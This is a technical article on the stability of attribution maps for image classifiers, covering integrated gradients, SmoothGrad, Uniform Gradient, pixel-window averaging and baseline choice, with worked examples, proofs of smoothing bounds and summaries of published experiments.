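# Averaging attribution maps over baselines, neighbouring pixels and paths, and combining it with noise-based training

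## Attribution maps and the three ways they can be unstable

An attribution map gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it mattered to one output. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and software usually shows the scores as a heatmap of the same shape as the image. Many papers use the older name, saliency map. Engineers use these maps to find faults in a network, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. Both uses assume that the map stays nearly the same when nothing important has changed. In their tutorial *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) require of every method that a small change to the input that does not change the network's decision should not change the attributions much.

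### The gradient map and integrated gradients

Write S(x) for the score that a network gives to some class when its input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The gradient map is the list of derivatives of that score:

G(x) = (∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂xₙ)

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes with one pixel. In a linear model, S = w·x, the gradient is the weight vector w for every input. In a deep network, the gradient describes the score's behaviour only in a small neighbourhood of x, and the maps tend to look noisy.

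Gradient maps also fail where the network has saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map gives the input no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1.

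Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows the straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with b = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, a property known as completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

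### Three instabilities in one small function

Papers use "stability" and "robustness" to mean several things. The function S(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is enough to show how these meanings differ. At the input (1.0, 1.1), the score is 1.1 and the gradient map is (1.1, 1.0), so x₁ ranks first.

The gradient map can be unstable to small changes of the input. If the input moves slightly, to (1.1, 1.0), the score is still exactly 1.1, but the gradient map is now (1.0, 1.1) and x₂ ranks first.

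Attributions can also change when the input stays at (1.0, 1.1) and only the explainer's settings change. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credit each variable with 0.55. With the baseline (1, 0), where the score is also 0, x₁ gets nothing and x₂ gets the whole 1.1. Changing the integration path can matter as much. If the path from (0, 0) raises x₁ to its final value before raising x₂, summing the gradients along it gives all the credit to x₂. Reversing the order gives it all to x₁. Each of these attributions sums to 1.1, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. The noise level and random seed are free choices of the same sort.

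The third source of instability is retraining. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were equal in every training example. A second training run might then produce the function x₁², which agrees with x₁x₂ on all the training data. Both functions have the score 1 at the input (1, 1), but the gradient map is (1, 1) for x₁x₂ and (2, 0) for x₁².

A natural response to any of these instabilities is to average. If the order in which the variables rise is arbitrary, we can average over both orders. From the baseline (0, 0), this gives 0.55 for each variable. From the baseline (1, 0), both orders give (0, 1.1), as before, so the average does too. Averaging over paths has removed the sensitivity to the path but not the sensitivity to the baseline. In real networks, does averaging over one source of variation also leave the sensitivity to the others?

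A little algebra narrows the question. Let A(x, c) be the map for input x under the explainer's choice c, and let Ā(x) be its average over c. When the input moves by d, the triangle inequality gives

‖Ā(x + d) − Ā(x)‖ ≤ average over c of ‖A(x + d, c) − A(x, c)‖

So the averaged map never moves further than the single maps move on average. It moves less only to the extent that their movements point in different directions and cancel. If every map moves the same way when the input changes, the average moves just as far, and adding samples won't help. The algebra doesn't determine how much cancels in a trained network, so experiments have to measure it. The algebra also assumes a distribution over c, which someone has to choose.

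### How researchers compare two maps

Four measures recur in the experiments.

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common, or |T ∩ T′|/k, where T and T′ are the two sets of top pixels. Two unrelated maps of n pixels would have about k/n of their top pixels in common, which is 2 percent for the top 1,000 pixels of an ordinary 224 × 224 image. Only exact positions count, so a top pixel whose score moves to a neighbouring pixel is treated as completely lost.

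Spearman's rank correlation ranks all n pixels in each map and compares the ranks. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σrᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where rᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel i. A value of 1 means both maps rank the pixels in the same order, and −1 means the orders are reversed. Each of the thousands of pixels with scores near zero counts as much as each of the few that a viewer would notice.

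The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing. It slides a small window over both maps and computes, in each position,

(2mm′ + c₁)(2v + c₂) / ((m² + m′² + c₁)(s² + s′² + c₂))

where m and m′ are the mean scores in the two windows, s² and s′² their variances, v their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps. Because it works on windows, SSIM registers whether local patterns match.

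Relative output stability (ROS) differs from the other three in taking account of the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected to earlier measures that divided the change in the map by the change in the input. Those measures assume that a model behaves alike on similar inputs. Where it does not, a faithful map ought to change. ROS therefore divides by the change in the model's logits, the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities:

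ROS = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

Here e(x) is the map, h(x) is the vector of logits, ε is a small floor, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The division in the numerator is feature by feature. Despite its name, the measure gives instability, so higher values are worse. It is easily skewed, because a feature with a score near zero can inflate the numerator and one bad x′ determines the result.

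ROS and the similarity measures can give conflicting results for the same network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to raise the loss, made maps more stable under input noise as measured by SSIM, but often less stable as measured by ROS.

### Input curvature and the fragility result

How far a gradient map moves when the input moves is a question about second derivatives. Let H be the input Hessian, the matrix with entries ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. For a small change d,

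G(x + d) − G(x) ≈ Hd

For the function x₁x₂, the Hessian H has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. The step d = (0.1, −0.1) therefore moves the gradient map by (−0.1, 0.1), which is the reversal described above. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map never moves. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the approximation to derive a bound. To first order, an input change of length δ can move the gradient map by at most δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, a measure of the model's curvature at that input.

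ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivative is zero inside each piece and the gradient jumps at the borders between pieces. The formula therefore describes these networks only after some smoothing. In practice, people who attack maps replace ReLU with a smooth approximation while they search for the perturbation.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use the number of input dimensions to explain why a change too small to see can alter an attribution map so much. For a single unit S = g(w·x), changing the input by d changes the gradient by the relative amount (w·d)g″/g′. If d changes every input value by the same small ε, with signs matching those of the weights, then w·d is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with n entries, that sum can reach √n. This is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image,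 which has 150,528 input values, and about 55 for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. Ghorbani and colleagues did find CIFAR-10 maps harder to disturb.

The single unit does not explain how pixels can change rank, because its gradient is always a multiple of w and a change of input only rescales the whole map. Reordering the pixels requires at least two units whose weight vectors point in different directions, as in the product x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4. In the single unit, the perturbation that changes the map most also changes the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues showed, algebraically for a two-layer network and by measurement on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, that these two directions can be orthogonal in larger networks. This makes it possible to change the map without changing the prediction.

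Integrated gradients depend on curvature too, but in a different proportion. For the single unit, Bhusal and colleagues bound the movement of the gradient map by C‖w‖²‖d‖, where C is the largest curvature of the activation function g. For integrated gradients the bound is

(L‖w‖ + ½C‖w‖²‖x − b‖) × ‖d‖

with L the largest slope of g. The factor ½ has a simple source: shifting the end of the line by d shifts a point a fraction t of the way along by only td, and t averages ½. The slope term appears because the formula multiplies by x − b, which itself changes by d. Even a perfectly linear model therefore has integrated gradients that move with the input, as they should. The curvature term grows with the distance from the baseline, so a remote baseline can cost some of what averaging along the line gains.

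Ghorbani and colleagues made the problem widely known with an experiment on SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network, using 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They searched for perturbations that altered the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label and changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount. One version of the search lowered the scores of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third moved the high scores into a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Across the experiments, the network's confidence hardly changed.

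Their control condition used no search and only added or subtracted 8 intensity levels at random at each pixel. Even so, on average fewer than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true for gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions back through the network layer by layer. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack, though still clearly vulnerable. The overall shape of the maps changed much less under random noise than the top-1,000 figure suggests, which is one reason critics distrust that measure.

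Ghorbani and colleagues interpret the instability of gradient maps as fragility in the network itself. A gradient map is by definition the network's sensitivity at one point, so the maps before and after a perturbation are both correct. Any method that steadies the map without changing the network must therefore leave out some of the network's actual variation, and using it requires an argument that the omitted variation does not matter.

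### The explainer's free choices

Mathematical results narrow the choices. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always give equal credit to variables that play identical roles. Later work added further proofs of uniqueness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that each proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. If averages over several paths are allowed, other methods satisfy the same axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, whereas the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the variables can be raised, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective.

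The choice of baseline is also unsettled. They advise picking one with a score near zero, but both (0, 0) and (1, 0) meet that criterion in the product example. Nielsen and colleagues list black images, dataset averages, blurred copies and random values as candidates, and report no consensus.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much such settings matter in practice. They took seven attribution methods, four ImageNet classifiers and 1,735 validation images that all four classified correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were adversarially trained versions of the same designs. For each image they made a reference map, changed one setting, made the map again and compared the two. The settings belonged to these methods:

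- SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. They raised the number of copies from 50 to 100, 200, 500 and 800.
- Sliding patch, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the drop in the class probability. They changed the size of the square.
- LIME, which hides random sets of image segments and estimates each segment's weight from the network's responses. They changed only the random seed.
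- Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest blur that destroys the prediction. They changed the seed that sets the starting point.

Average SSIM between the maps came out as follows:

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch, size ±1 pixel | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
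| Sliding patch, 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

For an ordinary ResNet-50, two runs of LIME that differ only in the seed produce maps with a similarity of 0.56. Adversarial training made the gradient-based maps and those of Meaningful Perturbation much more stable. It helped LIME much less, and the gain did not hold across all three similarity measures that Bansal and colleagues used. When patch sizes varied widely, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave less consistent maps than the ordinary one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robustness to changes in single pixels may not carry over to the masking of whole regions.

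The table contains two kinds of setting, and averaging more samples reduces the instability from only one of them. The seed and the sample size affect sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. It is about 14 percent of the spread of single-sample maps with 50 noisy copies, and about 3.5 percent with 800. The noise level and the patch width define the quantity being estimated, so changing them can change the map however many samples are averaged. Bansal and colleagues found SmoothGrad highly sensitive to its noise level in ordinary networks.

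They also compared the settings by their effect on accuracy scores. In LIME, changing the number of image segments moved one such score 130 times as much as changing the seed did. The seed matters far more to the reader of a single map than that ratio implies, because they first averaged the score over all 1,735 images, which largely cancels the random errors from a seed.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) isolates the instability that comes from an explainer's own randomness. It runs each explainer 50 times on the same input and model, then uses the overlap between the score distributions of neighbouring features to compute how far down the ranking a user can trust the order. The paper compares LIME with SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution over sampled combinations of features, on four tabular datasets. For a random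 forest, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's on every test case in two of the datasets, and on 74 and 96 percent of cases in the others. In the first two, SHAP's scores barely varied between runs, which Conti and colleagues put down to the large sample size. An explainer that gives identical scores on every run can still change by any amount when the input changes. A plain gradient map, for example, involves no random draw and repeats exactly, but Ghorbani and colleagues found it easy to disturb.

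### Retraining

Gradient-based methods have one narrow guarantee against changes in the trained network. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on every input receive equal attributions, whatever their internal parameters. Gradient maps and integrated gradients meet this condition, so their attributions stay the same when a second training run reaches the same function with different weights. The attributions can change when two runs agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, as x₁x₂ and x₁² might. Ordinary training uses random initial weights and a random data order, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the same function twice.

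Bansal and colleagues found that the gradient maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 and its adversarially trained counterpart had an average similarity of only 0.239 on images that both networks classified correctly. The two networks were trained by different methods, and their accuracy on the full validation set differs by almost 20 percentage points, so this comparison does not measure how much the maps would change if one training recipe were repeated with a new seed. It does show that networks can classify the same images correctly and still have very different maps.

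Some researchers average maps over several trained networks to deal with this variation. The gradient maps (1, 1) and (2, 0) are each correct for their own function, but their average, (1.5, 0.5), is not correct for either. Someone who wants to know which features carry information about the label may prefer the average, but an auditor who has to explain a decision made by one deployed network needs that network's map.

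## Averaging over noisy copies of the input and over neighbouring pixels

Papers on attribution maps use the word "smoothing" for two operations. Noise averaging adds random noise to the input many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps, so its result depends on how the network behaves near the original input. Pixel averaging replaces each score in one finished map with the mean of the scores around it. This step doesn't run the network and works the same way on any grid of numbers.

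### The SmoothGrad algorithm

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced noise averaging for gradient maps. The user chooses a noise level σ and a number of copies m. For each copy, the program draws a noise vector e, whose entries are independent normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and computes the gradient map at x + e. The output is the average

SG(x) = (1/m) × (G(x + e₁) + … + G(x + eₘ))

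This takes m gradient computations instead of one. Smilkov and colleagues also applied the procedure to integrated gradients and to guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the ReLU units.

They express the noise level σ as a share of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, noise of 10 to 20 percent gave sharp maps that still followed the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged all of this by eye, because nobody knows the correct map for an image. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps and integrated gradients, with highlights on the object rather than the background. They could not explain why the benefit was greatest for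 objects on a plain background. Adding noise during training as well improved the maps further, again judged by eye.

Using SSIM to compare maps, Bansal and colleagues found that the maps of ordinary networks still changed considerably when the number of copies rose above 50, which casts doubt on the 50-copy rule.

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that SmoothGrad works because the gradient fluctuates rapidly over very small distances. To illustrate this, they moved one image along a short line to an endpoint that a person could not tell apart from the original. At each step they recorded the derivatives of the score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. If such fluctuations are meaningless, a local average is a better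 guide than the gradient at any one point.

The plot shows that the gradient fluctuates, but not that the fluctuations are meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels in a raw map may be central to the network's decision.

### The gradient of a blurred model

As m grows, the SmoothGrad map approaches its expected value, E[G(x + e)]. Averaging and differentiation can change places here, so the expected map is the gradient of

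S_σ(x) = E[S(x + e)]

Wang and colleagues prove this identity and describe S_σ as the model's score after convolution with Gaussian noise. The convolution blurs the score across the space of all possible images and leaves the photograph itself sharp. The value of S_σ at a photograph is the average score of its noisy versions. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives an exact gradient map of the blurred model, not of the model that made the prediction.

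A one-variable example shows what the blur removes. Suppose the gradient of the score is sin(kx), a wave that fluctuates faster as k increases. The expected SmoothGrad map is

E[sin(k(x + e))] = exp(−k²σ²/2) × sin(kx)

With σ = 0.2, a slow wave with k = 1 keeps 98 percent of its height, and a fast one with k = 10 keeps 13.5 percent. The conjecture requires this, but averaging reduces fast variation whether or not the network's decisions depend on it.

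Noise averaging can also leave a map unchanged. The function x₁x₂ has the gradient map (x₂, x₁), and averaging the maps of copies with mean-zero noise gives (x₂, x₁) again at every noise level. Moving the input from (1.0, 1.1) to (1.1, 1.0) therefore still reverses the ranking of the two variables. This move shifts every noisy copy's map by the same amount in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce the shift.

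SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input into the region where the score still rises. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the expected map equals the probability that a noisy copy falls below 1. With σ = 0.4, which is 20 percent of the distance from 0 to 2, that probability is 0.006, so the input still gets almost no credit.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that if we fit a linear model by least squares to the scores of many noisy copies, its coefficients approach the expected SmoothGrad map. The coefficient of feature i is the covariance between that feature and the score, divided by σ². They call this procedure C-LIME because it is a simplified version of LIME for continuous features. It doesn't need gradients, only scores, but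 their bound on the number of copies required has an extra factor of n, the number of features.

### How fast the expected map can change

Suppose the gradient of S is never longer than L. A ReLU network always has such a limit, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. Its gradient still jumps at the borders between pieces, so the plain gradient map can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small step. The expected SmoothGrad map cannot. It changes by at most

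L × √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80 L/σ

per unit of input change, measuring both changes by Euclidean length.

To derive this, choose a unit direction u in the space of maps and write h(x) = u·G(x) for the component of the gradient along u. It lies between −L and L. The average of h over noisy copies is

∫ h(z) q(z − x) dz

where q is the Gaussian density. In this form x appears only inside q. When x moves along a unit direction v, the density changes at the rate q(z − x) × v·(z − x)/σ². Writing e for z − x, the rate of change of the average is

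(1/σ²) × E[(v·e) h(x + e)] ≤ (L/σ²) × E|v·e|

The dot product v·e is normal with standard deviation σ, and its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). Substituting this gives the bound. The derivation does not differentiate h, so the bound holds even though a ReLU network's gradient has jumps.

The function |x| shows that the constant cannot be smaller. It is a two-unit ReLU network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its gradient is −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so L = 1. At x = 0 the expected SmoothGrad map has slope exactly √(2/π)/σ. With σ = 0.1, a step from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the plain gradient by 2 and the expected SmoothGrad map by only 0.16.

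The constant comes from work on smoothed classifiers. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the lemma for a bounded function with σ = 1, and *GREAT Score* (2023) restates it for any σ. Both apply it to a model's outputs, whereas here it applies to the components of the gradient. The older *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) instead bounds the change in the smoothed gradient by L times the integral of the absolute difference between two shifted Gaussian densities. *DPlis* (2021) quotes the result as L/σ, which is about 25 percent looser.

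Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues give a smaller constant, L/(2σ), but the function |x| is a counterexample. They use Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance between the two noise distributions to the step length divided by 2σ. The averaged gradient can change by up to 2L times that distance, because the gradient can range from −L to L. Including this factor of two gives L/σ.

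For predictions, a bound can depend on the noise level alone. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that smoothing can be applied to any classifier at test time, and that a transformed version of the smoothed class probability then changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input change. This result underlies a family of robustness certificates. The bound for maps has to include L because gradients have no common upper limit, unlike probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

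Wang and colleagues bound the same rate by 2F/σ², where F is the largest absolute value of the score. This bound requires a limit on the score instead of its gradient, and it falls faster as the noise grows. They use it to derive a noise level, √(δF/L), above which SmoothGrad's bound is lower than the plain gradient map's for input changes up to length δ. Both bounds are for the worst case, and either map may be steadier in practice than its bound guarantees.

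For photographs, the 0.80 L/σ bound is informative only for very small changes. Two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L, so the bound gives a tighter limit only for input changes shorter than 2.5σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, this threshold is 0.5. A change of 8 intensity levels out of 255 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image has length 12.2. A change spread evenly over the image would have to be less than a third of a level per value to stay below 0.5.

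The noise spreads over 150,528 independent directions, and its standard deviation along any one of them is only 0.2. A perturbation of length 12.2 along one direction therefore moves the input by 61 standard deviations, even though the noise vector has a typical length of about 78. We therefore need experiments to find out whether SmoothGrad maps remain stable under perturbations of this size.

### What a finite sample loses

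The bound does not hold for the average of m maps that a program computes. For a ReLU network with fixed noise vectors, this average still jumps whenever a noisy copy crosses a border between linear pieces. In the |x| example with 50 copies, each crossing changes the average by 2/50 = 0.04, however small the change in the input. Using more copies makes the jumps smaller and more frequent, but no finite number of copies removes them.

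If the program draws new noise for each map, two maps of the same input differ. At x = 0, each noisy copy has a gradient of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average over 50 copies has a standard deviation of 0.14. Two runs typically differ by about 0.2, which is more than the difference between the expected maps at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01.

In general the root-mean-square error of the sample average is at most L/√m, or 0.14 L with 50 copies. This is small compared with the largest possible gradient but may not be small compared with the averaged map, which can be much shorter than L if the individual gradients largely cancel. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove that the average lies within ε of the expected map, with probability at least 1 − p, if

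m ≥ C × (L/ε)² × ln(n/p)

for some constant C that they do not specify. Doubling the number of features hardly changes the number of copies needed. If two inputs are both chosen in advance, their sampled maps then differ by at most the bound for the expected maps plus 2ε, with probability at least 1 − 2p. This does not cover an attacker who knows the noise vectors and searches for an input on which they give a misleading average.

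In their experiments, on synthetic data and on data from online shopping and finance, SmoothGrad converged with far fewer copies than the formula requires. Less noise made it converge faster and become stable with fewer copies. Stronger noise brings in more varied gradients from further away, so a small sample estimates their average less accurately, even though the smoothness bound improves as the noise grows.

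A larger σ makes the expected map smoother and more stable, but the map then describes a blurred model that is further from the real one. If σ were very large compared with the distances between images, every image would get nearly the same map.

### Uniform Gradient

Wang and colleagues also propose Uniform Gradient, which samples noisy inputs uniformly from within a radius r of the original instead of adding Gaussian noise. Its expected value is also the gradient of a blurred model, but the blur weights all inputs within that radius equally. The idea comes from Laplacian smoothing in computer graphics, which evens out a surface by replacing each point with an average of its neighbours.

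They attacked four kinds of map with perturbations of at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 intensity levels, designed to displace the top-scoring pixels. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-20 network and 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and took 50 samples for each averaging method. All the maps except integrated gradients were gradients multiplied by the input. They report areas under a curve over the logarithm of the perturbation size. Dividing these by 3, the length of the range, gives average values:

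| Dataset and measure | Gradient map | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-k score (higher is steadier) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, rank correlation (higher is steadier) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, cosine distance (lower is steadier) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, top-k score | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
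| CIFAR-10, rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, cosine distance | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The top-k score here is a variant of top-k intersection. According to the formula in Wang and colleagues' paper, it is the share of the perturbed map's total score that falls on the top k pixels of the original map.

On ImageNet, both averaging methods are steadier than the other two methods on all three measures. The measures conflict on CIFAR-10, where SmoothGrad has a lower rank correlation than the plain gradient map. The 0.98 for Uniform Gradient is also hard to believe, because its other two values are almost the same as the plain map's. The radius for CIFAR-10 was only 4 levels out of 255, much weaker noise than the 10 percent used for SmoothGrad.

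Uniform Gradient gave steadier maps than SmoothGrad on ImageNet, which the theory does not predict. For noise drawn uniformly and independently for each input value, the argument about shifted densities limits the change in the expected map to L/r times the sum of the absolute changes in the input. For a change spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that sum is 388 times the Euclidean length, so the guarantee is far weaker than for Gaussian noise. The uniform noise also had a smaller standard deviation, 0.12 (from a radius of 0.2) against 0.2 for SmoothGrad.

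### The Taylor-series objection

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, deny that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand the gradient map in a Taylor series around x and average over the noise. The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric, which leaves

E[G(x + e)] = G(x) + (σ²/2) ΔG(x) + (σ⁴/8) Δ²G(x) + …

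where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to every input value. The original gradient map is still there in full, followed by terms that contain only higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues look for a term that corresponds to smoothing, find none, and conclude that SmoothGrad adds information about higher derivatives instead.

The expansion is correct for sufficiently smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow, because the smoothing is an effect of the whole series. Take the wave sin(kx) again, with k = 10 and σ = 0.2. At each point the series is the height of the wave multiplied by

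1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + 0.67 − 0.27 + …

and the sum is 0.135, the damping factor found above. The first term is indeed the original gradient, and the later terms cancel most of it. Stopping after two terms would turn the wave upside down.

The objection also fits ReLU networks badly. Inside a linear piece, every derivative beyond the first is zero, so according to the series, SmoothGrad leaves the gradient map unchanged. For |x| at x = 0.01, with σ = 0.1, the series gives 1, but the true expected map is 0.08. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, but reply that neural networks can approximate smooth functions closely. But close scores do not guarantee close gradients. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 1.

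Their argument is still partly correct. The averaged map depends on the network's behaviour throughout a neighbourhood of x, so the gradient at x alone does not determine it. Describing SmoothGrad as the gradient map with the noise removed, as if the noise were measurement error, is therefore misleading.

The same expansion is more useful for VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Seo and colleagues show that the variance contains no term in the gradient itself. To leading order, the VarGrad score of feature i is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i of the input Hessian. A high score therefore means that the feature's gradient entry varies strongly under input noise, whether or not the entry is large.

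### Averaging neighbouring pixels

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, smooth a map by averaging the scores in a square window around each pixel. A window of radius w contains W = (2w + 1)² pixels, and the sum of its scores is divided by W even at the edge of an image, where part of the window is empty. They use the smoothed maps in versions of rank correlation that tolerate small shifts in position.

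In a gradient map, the average over a window is the effect per pixel of brightening the whole window. If every pixel in it becomes brighter by a small amount t, the score changes by t times the sum of their gradients. Unlike SmoothGrad, this average describes the original network, though it describes the network's response to changes in whole windows rather than single pixels.

Kamath and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. Let d be the difference between the maps, with the value dₚ at pixel p. Averaging is linear, so the difference between the smoothed maps at pixel i is (1/W) times the sum of dₚ over the window around i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of at most W numbers is at most W times the sum of their squares. Hence

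(smoothed difference at i)² ≤ (1/W²) × W × Σ dₚ² = (1/W) × Σ dₚ²

where the sums run over the window around i. Now add this up over all pixels i. Each pixel p belongs to at most W windows, so each dₚ² appears at most W times, and the factor 1/W cancels this. The total is at most the sum of dₚ² over the whole map, which is the squared distance between the original maps. Any limit on how far a raw map can move, such as the curvature bound, therefore also holds for the smoothed map.

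The proof depends on the rule for edges. If a program divided by the number of pixels present in each window, averaging could increase the distance. For example, in a row of three pixels with three-pixel windows, a difference of (5, 6, 5) would become (5.5, 5.33, 5.5), and the distance would rise from 9.27 to 9.43.

Averaging over neighbouring pixels helps most when a score moves by one pixel. For example, the distance between the one-dimensional maps (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6, 0) is √(36 + 36) = 8.49. Averaging over three-pixel windows gives (0, 2, 2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2, 2), which differ by 2 at two pixels, so the distance falls to √8 = 2.83. Smoothing also reduces each map's length from 6 to 3.46, but the distance still falls from 1.41 to 0.82 times the map's length.

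The proof does not guarantee that averaging lowers the relative distance, which can rise when a map's scores alternate in sign. For example, one map might have scores of 3, −3, 3, −3 and so on, and a second map might add 1 to each, giving 4, −2, 4, −2. Each score changes by 1 from a size of 3, so the relative change is 1/3. Away from the edges, averaging over three-pixel windows turns the first map into −1, 1, −1, 1 and the second into 0, 2, 0, 2. The scores still differ by 1, but those in the first map now have a size of only 1, so the relative change is 1. Averaging cancels most of the first map but does not reduce the change, because the change is the same at every pixel.

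Averaging has also reversed the signs. A pixel with a gradient of 3 now has an attribution of −1, because brightening it together with its two neighbours lowers the network's score. If the program takes absolute values before averaging, as many displays of image maps would suggest, the maps become 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, 2, 4, 2, and their relative change after averaging is instead 1/9.

Smoothing does not guarantee stable rankings either. In the map (0, 9, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0), the second pixel ranks first, and it still does if the two 4s become 5s. In the smoothed maps, the highest score around the 9 is 3 both times, but the highest score around the pair rises from 2.67 to 3.33, so the peak moves from the area around the 9 to the pair.

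Noise averaging and pixel averaging can be combined in either order with the same result, because both are linear, provided the program keeps the signs of the scores until the end. SmoothGrad's bound of 0.80 L/σ also holds for the expected combined map, since pixel averaging cannot increase the distance between two maps. The bound limits only the absolute change in the map, so if noise averaging cancels most of a gradient map, the small map that remains can still change by a large proportion of its size.

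## Averaging over baselines

Users who average over noise or pixels must still choose a baseline for integrated gradients. Many choose a black image, which gives every black pixel in the input a score of exactly zero, even if the network recognises the object by its black parts. The formula multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between input and baseline, which is zero at those pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale, whose black parts are missing from the map.

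A white baseline likewise gives white pixels no credit, and the problem also occurs outside images. In a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk.

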